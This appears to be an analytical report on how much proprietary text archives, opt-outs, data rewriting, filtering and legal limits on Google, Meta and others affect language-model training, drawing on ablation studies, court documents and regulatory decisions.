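Developers already reuse text in production. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and then on another trillion from a stricter selection of the same corpus. Changes to the training recipe can also make the same text more useful. Xu and colleagues hid random words from the model during part of its training to discourage memorising, and estimated that this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) used larger models and groups of models working together, and estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times more data to match the result. Both experiments used tiny corpora (100 to 400 million tokens for the first, 200 million for the second)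 and used compute freely, which few labs would do while they still had fresh text.

### Rewriting existing text

A developer can also have a model rewrite its corpus. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes two common kinds of rewriting, which turn a messy web page into either clear, Wikipedia-style prose or questions and answers. The rewrite adds few facts but presents the existing ones in another form, often with the clutter removed.

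Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, calculated the best share of rewrites in a corpus, counting the compute needed to write them. When ordinary text was plentiful, that share rose with the compute budget, from under 10% for their smallest runs to 32% for runs of 10²² operations. At that budget, a 22-billion-parameter model trained on 32% rewrites had a loss of 0.983 bits per byte on a broad set of test texts, against 1.061 for one trained only on ordinary text.

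That is a 7% improvement, far more than the 0.8% from doubling the text in the worked example, but much of it came from outside the corpus. The model that wrote the rewrites had been trained on a lot of code, while the ordinary corpus contained little, and the improvement was by far the largest on code. On Wikipedia text, it was only about 1%.

Their other experiment is closer to the situation of a lab that has run out of text. They trained a model on only 5 billion tokens, then had it rewrite that text for a new model of the same size. The only outside data was a stronger model's rewrites of 1,000 documents, which they used to teach the first model the task. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the best mixture of original and rewritten text beat the best run on the original text alone. The 3-billion-parameter model trained only on originals started to get worse once its training budget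 exceeded three epochs. For question answering, though, repeating the originals worked better than rewriting until the budget passed six epochs. Rewriting also helped less when they started from a better corpus.

Rewriting mostly doesn't favour the firm that already has the best model. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that, in earlier experiments, rewriters with more than 8 billion parameters produced no better training text than smaller ones, and a mixture with about 30% synthetic text worked well. *BeyondWeb* (2025), which describes a rewriting method that helped to produce a 7-trillion-token corpus, also found that a better rewriter doesn't reliably write better training data. Any well-funded lab can therefore use rewriting, including a data-rich firm, though such a firm has less need to.

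### Who is short of text

The amount of text will limit frontier labs once they have repeated and rewritten the good public text as often as is useful. If a developer increases model size and text equally, four times the compute requires twice the text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* puts annual growth at fourfold for pretraining compute and 3% for web text, so demand for text would double every year while supply barely grew. At those rates, training on all the text four times would delay a shortage by only about two years.

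A conventional model would need around 15 trillion parameters to use up the 300 trillion tokens that Epoch AI estimates as the usable public stock, and training it would take 300 times the compute of the smaller run in the worked example. But two common practices bring the limit closer. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends, because a small model costs less to run, as *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) explains. DeepSeek's smaller V4 model was trained on more than 110 tokens per parameter. Many models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which reduces the compute needed for training. DeepSeek's larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates 49 billion at a time, so training on its whole corpus would take only about 10²⁵ operations. A lab with plenty of chips and a model like this could use up the public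 stock much sooner, which would make a private archive more valuable than the worked example suggests.

Many languages are already short of text. According to Muennighoff and colleagues, a large web corpus contained only about 100 million tokens each of Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian after filtering, 150,000 times less than the 15 trillion in the worked example. At that scale, each doubling lowers the loss by more than 0.4 under the formula, although the formula is unreliable for so little text. Meta's posts in more than 100 languages could be an advantage here, even if they add little in English. Mixing in other material also helps. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code to English text could double the effective amount of data, even for tasks without code. The evidence on rewriting is weaker because most studies have used English, a limitation noted in *Synthetic Rewriting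 as a Quality Multiplier* (2026), which tested rewriting on Portuguese.

Specialist fields are short of text too. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists high-quality code, mathematics and medicine as examples. Code also tolerates the least repetition. In some fields each new example costs money, such as a scan that a doctor must label or a physics simulation that takes hours to run. Bryant and Liu's version of the scaling law separates unique examples from repeated ones and includes the price of data. As that price rises, the cheapest way to reach a given loss uses a smaller dataset and more epochs.

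## Experiments that add or remove a source of text

The scaling formula treats all text as equally useful, which it isn't. Ablations can measure how much one source contributes to a model's performance, but the firms that own large archives rarely publish the results, so most of the evidence comes from academics working with small models. One exception became public through a lawsuit.

### From raw pages to a training set

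Developers throw away most of what they collect before training begins. The developers of *Olmo 3* published figures for each step. They took 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, extracted the main text from the code of each web page, and then cut the collection down:

| Step | What it removes | Web documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based filters | Spam and adult sites, very short or long pages, pages full of symbols or repetition, text not in English | 38.8 billion |
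| Exact matching | Identical copies | 12.8 billion |
| Approximate matching | Copies that differ only in details such as a header | 9.8 billion |
| Passage matching | Boilerplate that recurs across pages | 9.7 billion |
| Final selection | Low-quality pages and surplus topics | 3.15 billion |

About one document in 80 reached the final mix. The language filter caused some of this loss, and much of the rest occurred because Common Crawl's snapshots repeatedly revisit the same pages. A search engine that keeps one current copy of each page would probably throw away a smaller share.

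The Olmo developers then used small classifiers to sort the remaining pages into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality. To decide how much of each topic to use, they trained many models with 30 million parameters on different mixtures and fitted formulas to predict test results from the mixture. The best mixture contained far more science, mathematics and software than the web does. On models with a billion parameters, it reduced the average error across 54 tests, although results on 13 of them were slightly worse. The developers also repeated the best pages up to seven times. In the finished corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens, 76% came from web pages, 14% from academic papers and 7% from code. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together made up 0.04%.

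The choice of filter can greatly affect a model's test scores. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, trained the same 3-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens from each of five English corpora, all built largely from Common Crawl. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of school and professional subjects where guessing scores 25%, the models scored between 28% and 47%. Their averages over ten tests varied less, from 44.3 to 48.1. The model with the lowest MMLU score was trained on a corpus that favours educational pages, and it scored highest on a test of elementary science.

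The researchers work at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, and their own corpus ranked first, so an independent comparison might find a smaller gap. But their explanation for the gap is plausible. Standard filters discard pages with many symbols, which removes mathematics and code along with the garbage. Those filters would have kept 12.7 billion of the 39.1 billion documents at that stage, while the relaxed rules kept 34.2 billion.

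All five corpora draw on the same public archive, so these differences come from the developers' methods, not from who owns the data. A firm with a mediocre archive and a good filter could build a better corpus than a firm with a huge archive and a poor filter.

### General ability without most of the web

A more drastic test is to give up most copyrighted text. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled about 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, such as research papers, government documents, old books, wikis and code. The collection has almost no modern commercial books and only the small part of the web licensed for reuse. Filtering reduced it from 7,558 to 1,838 gigabytes, and the code within it from 4,775 to 260.

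To decide on the mixture, the team trained a separate small model on each source that was large enough, and found that a source's size was a poor predictor of its quality. American patents were the second-largest source but made up only 4% of the training mix. Open-access research papers took up less than a third as much space as patents after filtering, but the team repeated them six times and they made up 27%.

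The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Comma, on 1 trillion tokens and another on 2 trillion, and compared them with models of the same size whose developers had used unlicensed text:

| Model | Training tokens | Average of 11 tests | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 trillion | 54.5 | 40.3 | 72.6 | 27.6 |
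| Comma (open text) | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 |
| Comma (open text) | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 |

Comma did about as well overall, and better on academic knowledge and on HumanEval, a programming test. It was clearly worse on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Kandpal and colleagues cite research suggesting that HellaSwag scores depend on personal blogs, tutorials and writing about hobbies and sports, which their collection has little of. This is some evidence that models learn something from ordinary people's writing that they don't learn from papers and patents, which would be an advantage for the firms that host that writing.

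Llama 2 and the other rivals date from 2023 and early 2024, and Comma benefited from newer methods of filtering and mixing data. The team's smaller experiment is a fairer test because it trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter design on 28 billion tokens from each corpus. The model trained on FineWeb, a well-filtered web corpus, averaged 43.7, and the one trained on the open text averaged 40.8. Leaving out most of the web therefore lowered the average by about three points, nearly all of them from common-sense tests. On MMLU the two models scored about the same (29.5 for the open text and 29.1 for FineWeb).

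The amounts of compute and text made a bigger difference. Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, averaged 71.3 on the 11 tests, almost 14 points above the better Comma model. No change of source in these experiments had as large an effect, though newer methods also account for some of the gap.

### Leaving out the sites that refuse

Many website owners now ask AI crawlers not to collect their pages. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured what a developer loses by complying. They took an educational web corpus and removed every page from sites that, as of January 2025, refused crawlers from AI firms or from Common Crawl. This cut the corpus by 8% and removed most of the text from large publishers such as the New York Times. They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, one with the full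 corpus and one with the reduced version.

On ten tests of general knowledge, the model trained without the opted-out sites averaged 42.8 and the model trained with them averaged 42.5. The lead came entirely from one test of resolving ambiguous pronouns. Without that test, the first model would have been 0.3 points behind, which is still a very small difference. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, a further 4% of the text, the average was 42.6. Scores didn't fall even on questions about recent events and politics.

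The likely reason is that the facts survive on blogs and smaller sites that quote or republish news articles, even when a publisher withdraws its own copy. The researchers found passages from the New York Times in pages that remained in the reduced corpus.

The model trained on the reduced corpus was still worse at facts from tables and lists and more easily fooled by false claims written to mislead. The clearest loss was in medicine, where nine of the blocked sites, including WebMD and the publisher BioMed Central, supplied about 10 billion tokens. When the researchers restored medical sites for the last stage of a 1.7-trillion-token run, scores rose from 61.4 to 63.0 on questions about biomedical research and from 44.5 to 46.9 on public health and science claims. Adding unrelated mathematics and science sites raised the score on public health and science claims by 1.1 points, so differences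 of about a point may be noise. In a shorter run, the medical sites gave no consistent gain.

Medical publishers' text is unusual because it is accurate, specialised and harder to find paraphrased elsewhere. A firm with an archive like this is more likely to have an advantage than one whose archive mostly duplicates the public web.

### Recall of particular books

Text can also improve a model's memory without improving its reasoning. The best-known evidence concerns Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that one programmer compiled for training language models. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) tested whether commercial models recalled the books in it better than other books. They used 12,916 books, about half of them in Books3. From each book they took up to 100 short passages, hid one name in each, and asked the model to fill it in without telling it the title.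 The task is very hard unless the model was trained on the book or on something that quotes it.

Simply comparing a model's scores on books inside and outside Books3 would be misleading, because books that end up in a pirate library may be more popular than books that don't. The researchers therefore used the year of publication, since Books3 has many titles from around 2011 to 2018 and few from later years. If a book's year affects a model's score only through Books3, then better scores for the years that Books3 covers well must be due to Books3.

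By this method, inclusion in Books3 raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by 23% and GPT-4o's by 21%. Claude, Gemini and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gained 7% to 9%, and the smallest Llama, with 8 billion parameters, did not gain. These percentages seem large because the starting scores were low. GPT-4o got about 11 of every 100 names right, and inclusion in Books3 added about two.

Sag argues in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* that the result is an artifact of the method and of a very narrow definition of performance. His objection to the method is reasonable, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data ended in 2021 and so couldn't include anything about books from 2022, and because other pirate libraries may favour the same years as Books3. His objection to the definition is even stronger. Few users need a model to guess a character's name from a passage in an obscure novel, and Jia and Nagaraj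 acknowledge that the test is narrow. They still say their result refutes the claim that any single source has a negligible effect on performance, but it does so only for performance on questions about that source.

The improvement was greater for less popular books. A model can learn about a famous novel from reviews, summaries and quotations on the web, but the full text may be the only source for an obscure one. This pattern fits the medical result and suggests that exclusive text matters most for facts that nobody else has repeated.

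In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3. They fed each model 50 tokens of a book at a time and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, however, had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely, and could reproduce nearly all of the Harry Potter novel from its opening words. Memorising a novel could create legal problems for a developer, but the study provides no evidence that it makes a model more capable.

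### Books in Meta's own tests

Meta tested whether books improve general ability by replacing part of a Llama model's training data with books from Library Genesis, a shadow library, and retraining the model. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, rose by 4.5% with a mixture of science, technology and fiction books, and by 6% with fiction alone. There were similar gains on a test of social common sense. The results came out in documents from *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit by writers over Meta's use of pirated books, which Business Insider reported on in 2025.

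The authors argued that the tests showed Meta knew their books were valuable and took them anyway. Meta's side answered that no individual book mattered, and that a single book changed the model's scores by less than 0.06%, which is no different from noise. Both could be right, because a whole library can be valuable even if no single title measurably changes the scores. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in June 2025, mainly because the authors had offered too little evidence that Llama would harm the market for their books.

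The question is whether a whole archive gives its owner an advantage, and a gain of 4% to 6% from one type of text would be worth having. But BoolQ is an unreliable test. The Olmo developers dropped it from their evaluations because models tended to swing between mostly answering yes and mostly answering no, which changes the score without any change in understanding. A gain on BoolQ alone could be luck. The gain on the common-sense test makes that less likely, and it also fits Comma's weakness on everyday scenes, which are common in novels.

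*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) compares 7-billion-parameter models trained with and without material from Norwegian publishers. Adding books and newspapers tended to improve performance on a range of Norwegian tasks, but adding fiction seemed to make it worse. The fiction result conflicts with Meta's, possibly because the tests differed or because the fiction displaced a different kind of text. Norwegian also has much less web text than English, so a library of edited books probably adds more there. The Norwegian result is more relevant than Meta's to a firm with an archive in a smaller language.

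### A financial archive against a general model

In 2023 Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, tried to use its private archive to build a better language model, and the results were discouraging. It trained BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters, on 345 billion tokens of general text and 363 billion tokens of financial text that it had gathered over many years. About 298 billion of the financial tokens came from web pages Bloomberg had collected, and only about 5 billion came from its own news and analysis.

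BloombergGPT beat general models of similar size on financial tasks. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, compared its published results with those of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in the same month as BloombergGPT. GPT-4 correctly answered 76% of questions that required calculations from company reports over several turns of conversation, while BloombergGPT answered 43%. GPT-4 was also better at judging the sentiment of financial news, but BloombergGPT was slightly better at identifying the names of people and organisations in financial documents.

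The two models differed in almost everything, so this was not an ablation. GPT-4's training took roughly a hundred times as much compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, and OpenAI had done more post-training. GPT-4 might have been even better at finance with Bloomberg's archive added to its training data. But the comparison does show that a specialised archive couldn't make up for such a large gap in compute and methods, even in the archive's own subject. The result is more relevant to specialist companies hoping to beat the labs with their own documents than to today's data-rich firms, which can afford frontier-scale compute.

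### How good social media posts are

Meta and SpaceXAI hold mostly posts, which vary widely in quality. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested some of the worst. They continued pretraining four open-weight models (0.5 to 8 billion parameters) on posts from X, then gave them all the same instruction tuning. They defined "junk" as posts that were both short (under 30 tokens) and popular (more than 500 likes, reposts and replies), and compared it with longer, less popular posts.

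As the share of junk in the training text rose from zero to 100%, accuracy fell from 74.9% to 57.2% on science questions that require reasoning, and from 84.4% to 52.3% on a test of finding information in long documents. Further training on clean text reversed only part of the decline. A post's popularity predicted harm better than its length did, so the posts that rank highest in a platform's own popularity statistics may be among the worst to train on.

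The experiment exaggerates the danger to a real lab. No lab would finish pretraining a model on only viral posts, and a small share of them in a corpus of trillions of tokens would presumably do much less harm. But the experiment shows that a firm can't assume its posts help just because it has many of them. If posts on X average 20 tokens, as assumed earlier, the typical post would be too short for the comparison group.

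When Li and colleagues ran their quality filter over Common Crawl, it removed pages from online communities at well above the average rate. It usually removed them for sentence fragments, garbled text and clutter rather than for false or foolish content, so a firm that holds clean copies of the original posts might be able to keep more of them than one that relies on crawled pages.

Some writing by users is excellent training material. Kandpal and colleagues repeated text from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, six times, and it made up 13% of their training mix. The Olmo developers trained their quality classifier partly on answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, using them as examples of good text. They also had a model turn discussions from Reddit's academic forums into multiple-choice questions. In a short training run on 10 billion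 tokens, half of them from these questions, the model scored three points higher on MMLU than one trained on web pages alone. Some of that gain comes from the format, since MMLU is also a multiple-choice test.

In each of these examples, people wrote at some length to explain something, and the developers selected or rewrote the text. An archive of posts could be useful after similar treatment, but it would be much smaller. Meta would also need to find enough explanatory writing among Facebook and Instagram posts, which people mostly write for friends and followers.

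### From small models to frontier ones

All these experiments used models far smaller than frontier models. The academic models had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and frontier models probably have hundreds of times as many. Whether the results apply to frontier models depends on what is measured.

Results about recall probably understate the effect at the frontier, because larger models memorise more. Jia and Nagaraj found no benefit from Books3 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama and a clear one in the 70-billion-parameter version. Fan and colleagues warn that their models may have been too small to memorise much. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions about New York Times articles, their model trained on the full corpus got 28.9% right, and the one trained without the opted-out sites got 27.5%. Guessing would score 25%, and the 1.4-point difference could easily be chance. GPT-4o answered 89.8% of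 the same questions correctly without being shown the articles. It may have trained on them or learned the facts from other pages, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

For general ability, the ranking of sources seems to carry over from small models to large ones better than the size of the gaps. The Olmo developers chose the mixture for a 32-billion-parameter model from experiments on models a thousand times smaller, so they presumably expected small models to give useful guidance. The CuraWeb corpus led its closest rival by 1.8 points after 200 billion tokens and by 1.95 after a trillion, though these runs are still tiny by frontier standards. Small models also score so badly on mathematics and advanced science, which are among the abilities on which labs now compete, that researchers can't tell whether a source helps with them. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this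 problem in their own tests.

Another difference is how much spare text is available. An academic who removes 8% of a corpus has plenty of other text to replace it, so every model in the comparison is still trained on 100 billion tokens. A frontier lab that has already used the good public text would have to fill the gap with repeated or rewritten text, so even an ordinary source could help that lab more than these experiments imply.

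## Why firms cannot train on everything they hold

A lab that has already used the good public text could gain even from an ordinary archive, so a data-rich firm has good reason to train on everything it holds. But the firm lacks permission to use much of that data in its general model. A publisher may have agreed to appear in a search engine but not to help train a chatbot, and a business customer's contract may forbid training altogether. Quality filters also remove data, and they left the Olmo developers with about one web page in 80.

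Companies rarely disclose how much data they lose this way. The most detailed evidence is an internal Google document that became public through the US government's lawsuit over Google's search monopoly.

### Google's plan for a Search-only model

Google's *Search GenAI &lt;&gt; Gemini v3* (2024) is a draft plan dated August 26, 2024. The staff who wrote it proposed a small version of the coming Gemini 3 model that only Google Search would use. One attraction was that such a model could learn from data that Google kept out of its general models, which serve the Gemini app and the customers of its cloud service, Vertex AI. They listed four examples:

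| Data | What they proposed | Why a general model lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Restore pages that Google had filtered out | The publishers had opted out of Gemini training |
| Search queries | Attach anonymised queries to selected pages | Google reserved the data for Search |
| Search sessions | Add records of what people did during a series of searches | Apparently the same |
| YouTube | Look into getting access to a large collection of videos | Search could use it, but Gemini and Vertex could not |

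According to a comment on the draft, the team would probably train the model in two phases, with the search-specific datasets, which cloud customers "cannot use", in a separate bundle. The restricted data would therefore improve Google's search results but not the model that Google sells to developers, which is also the one outsiders test and rank.

Google staff estimated that filtering out pages whose publishers had opted out had removed 80 billion of 160 billion tokens. In court in May 2025, Judge Mehta asked Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, whether the opt-outs had removed 50% of the tokens, and Collins said that was correct. Deccan Herald carried Bloomberg's report of the hearing as *Google can train search AI with web content even after opt-out*.

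That exchange makes the loss sound larger than it was. The estimate is "just for" one subset of the data, which appears as "Indies" in the public copy, probably a scanning error for "Indics", meaning text in Indian languages. The subset was about 1% as large as the corpus Meta used for Llama 3.1, and its 50% loss can't be applied to everything Google had crawled. Fan and colleagues lost only 8% of their corpus by obeying opt-outs.

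If the subset was Indian-language text, losing it may still have mattered. For a model trained only on that text, the scaling formula implies that going from 80 to 160 billion tokens lowers the model's loss by about 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the constants, several times the reduction from doubling 15 trillion tokens. A real model would gain less, because it also learns from trillions of tokens in other languages.

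### How valuable the withheld data might be

NavBoost is a system that uses people's clicks to rank search results. One commenter thought that its anonymised queries "could be huge", because another kind of query data, which Google called "aquarium queries", had already raised scores on the multiple-choice exam MMLU.

This is the best direct evidence that Google's search logs can improve a model's general ability. Most searches are only a few words long, but a query attached to a page that answers it may work like a question paired with an answer, which is useful training text. If so, rivals can make something similar, as the Olmo developers did with Reddit discussions.

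The evidence is also thin. The commenter didn't say how large the gain was or which model achieved it, and the people making these claims were arguing for a project. Another reviewer asked whether the team's planned tests were reliable, since the team would "over-optimize" for them.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested in a comment on a briefing document that Google train one model with search data, including rankings, and compare it with a model trained without that data. The comparison would have tested the value of the data that people most often credit with giving Google an advantage. When a government lawyer asked whether Google had ended up building a model with search data, Collins answered, "Not that I'm aware."

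Another Google witness, senior director of engineering Phiroze Parakh, described a narrower use. Search Engine Roundtable's *Deposition* (2025), citing The Information, reports his testimony that Google had used search data to pretrain the model behind AI Overviews, the summaries above search results. Collins and Parakh may have been describing different models.

Google can also use its search engine to improve training without putting any logs into the training text. In an internal email about training Gemini, an employee wrote that search signals would help the team give more weight to authoritative pages and less to spam. Filters have a large effect on what a model learns, so this may be one of the most useful things Google gets from running a search engine. Publishers' opt-outs don't prevent this, although the US judgment requires Google to share its spam scores with competitors.

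### Google-Extended and the exception for Search

Publishers can keep their sites out of training for future Gemini models by adding a line to robots.txt, a file of rules for crawlers. The line names Google-Extended, a control that Google introduced in September 2023. Googlebot still fetches the pages, as Google-Extended isn't a separate crawler. The line also stops the Gemini app from grounding its answers in the site, which means looking up its pages to answer a user's question. Opting out doesn't affect a site's ranking or its inclusion in search results, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Updates Gemini/Vertex AI User Agent Documentation*.

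Collins testified that the control covered only Google DeepMind's work. DeepMind trained Gemini without the opted-out pages and passed the model to the search division, which could train it further on those pages. When the government's lawyer asked him about this, he answered, "Correct — for use in search." This is why the staff behind the 2024 plan thought a Search-only model could get the 80 billion tokens back.

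A publisher that also wanted to stay out of AI Overviews had to use one of the older search controls. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) compared them in the January 2026 consultation paper for its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026):

| Control | What it does | Effect on search traffic |
|---|---|---|
| noindex | Removes a page from Google's results and from AI answers in Search | Ends it for that page |
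| nosnippet | Keeps the link, but removes the description and keeps the page out of AI answers in Search | Large loss; Google's own research found a 45% fall when it cut down the descriptions |
| Google-Extended | Keeps pages out of Gemini training and out of grounding outside Search | None, according to Google |

Most publishers depend on Google for readers, so the CMA concluded that they had no realistic option but to let Googlebot crawl their sites. That gave Google material for its AI answers on terms competitors couldn't match. This argument, like Cloudflare's complaint, is stronger for AI search than for general models.

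### New limits in Britain and the European Union

The CMA's January proposal would have let publishers keep their pages out of grounding in Search, but not out of training Google's search models. Publishers objected that Google could get around the rule by fine-tuning those models on the pages. Google replied that fine-tuning had nothing to do with lost traffic, and that a ban could make Google worse at judging how relevant the excluded pages were. In its final decision on June 3, the CMA extended the opt-out to training, including fine-tuning.

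Before the decision, Google confirmed to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that it could exclude pages withheld through Google-Extended when fine-tuning models that only write AI answers in Search. It could not remove pages from models already trained on them, and the CMA didn't require it to. Under the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, the requirement took effect on December 3, 2026, and controls for individual pages follow in March 2027.

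The UK rule applies only to what Google shows to people in the UK. Google may not pay another company to crawl a site that has opted out, but it may use open datasets that contain the same pages. The CMA also decided against making Google run separate crawlers for search and AI, the remedy Cloudflare wants, because it thought better controls would work as well and burden Google less.

The CMA didn't expect the rule to make Google's models much worse, since Google already has a large index and can pay for content. This fits Fan and colleagues' finding that excluding sites that had opted out reduced models' general ability only slightly.

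The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation of Google in December 2025. It covers Google's use of publishers' pages in AI answers and, as CBINews reports, its use of YouTube creators' videos to train AI. Creators must accept terms that let Google use their videos, while YouTube's terms forbid rival developers to scrape them. If the Commission objects to this combination, Google might have to let creators opt out of training or give rivals access to the videos, and either would reduce YouTube's value as proprietary data. Google says it trains on only a subset of YouTube's videos and honours its agreements with creators and media companies.

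The investigation continued through the autumn of 2026. Over the summer the Commission asked publishers whether they would use the opt-out from AI search that Google had introduced worldwide in June (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*). In October five French publisher groups submitted more evidence (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). Fines could reach 10% of Google's worldwide annual revenue.

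A right to refuse reduces Google's data only if publishers use it, and many hesitate because AI answers now sit at the top of the results page. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out*, found that some British publishers wanted to see how many clicks those answers bring them before deciding whether to opt out. Other publishers mainly want money. In August a French press association asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*. If that succeeded, Google would keep the data but pay more for it.

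### Posts, messages and email

EU privacy law limits how Meta and X can train on personal data, even in public posts. A company needs a legal basis to train on that data. Meta and X have relied on the "legitimate interests" basis, which allows a company to use personal data without consent if its need for the data outweighs the effect on people's rights. People can object to this use.

Meta paused its plan to train on Europeans' posts in June 2024, after a request from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises it for the EU. It began training in May 2025, with clearer notices and an easier objection form, after a court in Cologne rejected a German consumer group's attempt to stop it. Meta uses adults' public posts and comments, and leaves out private messages and the accounts of people under 18. The dispute delayed the training by nearly a year, and Meta cannot use the posts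 of people who objected, but it can still use most of the data.

X started training Grok on Europeans' posts in 2024 without asking them, and the Irish regulator took it to court that August. X agreed to give up the posts it had collected from European users between May 7 and August 1. If Europeans write a fifth of X's 500 million daily posts and each post has 20 tokens, those posts contained about 170 billion tokens, or about 1% of Llama 3.1's corpus. The regulator opened a broader inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025.

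Private communications are a much bigger exclusion. Google said in November 2025 that it doesn't train Gemini on the contents of Gmail. Meta can't train on most WhatsApp messages, because they are encrypted so that only the people in the conversation can read them. According to the summary it published for the EU, Google does train on some user data, including chats with the Gemini app, and gets consent where the law requires it.

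### Business customers' documents

Google and Microsoft also store vast numbers of contracts, spreadsheets, engineering documents and private code in their office software and cloud services. This professional work is probably much better training material than posts. Google's cloud terms bar it from training on customers' data without their permission, and Microsoft promises not to train its foundation models on its business customers' documents and prompts. OpenAI and Anthropic make similar promises by default.

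Promises not to train on customers' documents without permission rule out more potential training data for Google and Microsoft than for other labs, because Google and Microsoft store far more documents. These promises are also the limits least likely to disappear. Companies won't upload trade secrets to a service that might use them to train a model their competitors use, and business customers bring in a lot of revenue. A firm could still ask for permission or pay for it, but so could a rival.

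### Limits that firms choose

A defender of the data advantage could reply that many of these limits are policies rather than laws, and that a firm under enough pressure could drop them. No US law made Google introduce Google-Extended, and Google itself interpreted that control as exempting Search. Other firms have loosened their policies. LinkedIn, for example, left out its European members when it started training on profiles and posts in 2024, but included them from November 2025 unless they opted out. Contracts can also remove a limit. Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, reports that new deals with Google prevent publishers from opting out of AI indexing.

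The amount of its own data that a firm may train on can change, but the rules have become stricter since 2024, and some voluntary limits now have legal force. EU copyright law lets publishers reserve their works from commercial data mining. Google lists its Google-Extended control among the ways it honours those reservations, so it could no longer drop that control in Europe without replacing it.

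Loosening the limits on web pages wouldn't give Google much advantage over its rivals, since many more sites block OpenAI's and Anthropic's crawlers than block Googlebot. Google could gain more from search logs, email and business documents. These are exclusive largely because people handed them over for another purpose and expect them to stay private, which is also largely why their use is restricted.

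Google had a strong motive to relax its limits in August 2024, when ChatGPT was far ahead of Gemini in users. Its staff argued that the withheld data would help, but Google apparently kept the opted-out pages and most of the search data out of its general model. Its managers may have thought the gain too small to justify breaking promises to publishers and users. They may also have feared the legal risk, since Mehta had ruled against Google only three weeks before the date on the plan. Only the first explanation would imply that the data was worth fairly little to a general model.

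## Data produced by users, paid experts and other models

Much of the data behind recent gains in coding and agent work came from sources other than company archives. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps using software, and few archives show a person working that way. So labs have collected logs from their own users, paid experts to write tasks, built simulated workplaces and had other models write training text, all of which they can do without owning a search engine or a social network.

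### Why archives rarely show how people work

A web page usually contains the result of somebody's work and little about how they got there. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an essay that traces models' weaknesses to gaps in their training data, gives the example of scientific papers, which leave out most of the failed experiments and the arguments between colleagues. Google's search logs show which link a person clicked, but not what they did with the page. Most posts are too short to describe a long task. Tutorial videos show more of the process, but presenters tend to edit out their mistakes, and few videos follow a job that takes all day.

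Code repositories are different because programmers save their work as they go. Each saved change, or commit, records which lines changed and usually includes a note on why. A site such as GitHub keeps the bug report, the proposed fix, the reviewers' objections and the final version together. The essay counts 28 million public repositories, with more than a billion commits, and credits this record for models' rapid progress in programming.

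It offers no experiment to support that, and code has another advantage that may matter as much. Serious projects usually include automated tests, which make it easy to check whether a model's changes work. Either way, Microsoft gets little exclusive benefit from owning GitHub, since anyone can copy the public repositories.

### Logs from users

A log contains what a person asked, what the model answered and what the person did next. In a coding tool, that includes whether they kept the model's code, rewrote it or complained. Developers can finetune a model on conversations that went well, train it to prefer a user's corrected version to its own answer, or turn users' reactions into rewards for reinforcement learning. Logs also show which requests the model handles badly, so developers know what other data to commission.

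Users supply this material free. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, reports that users sent about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT launched. If each message had 50 tokens, the users' side alone would come to 47 trillion tokens a year, more than ten times the earlier estimate for posts on X.

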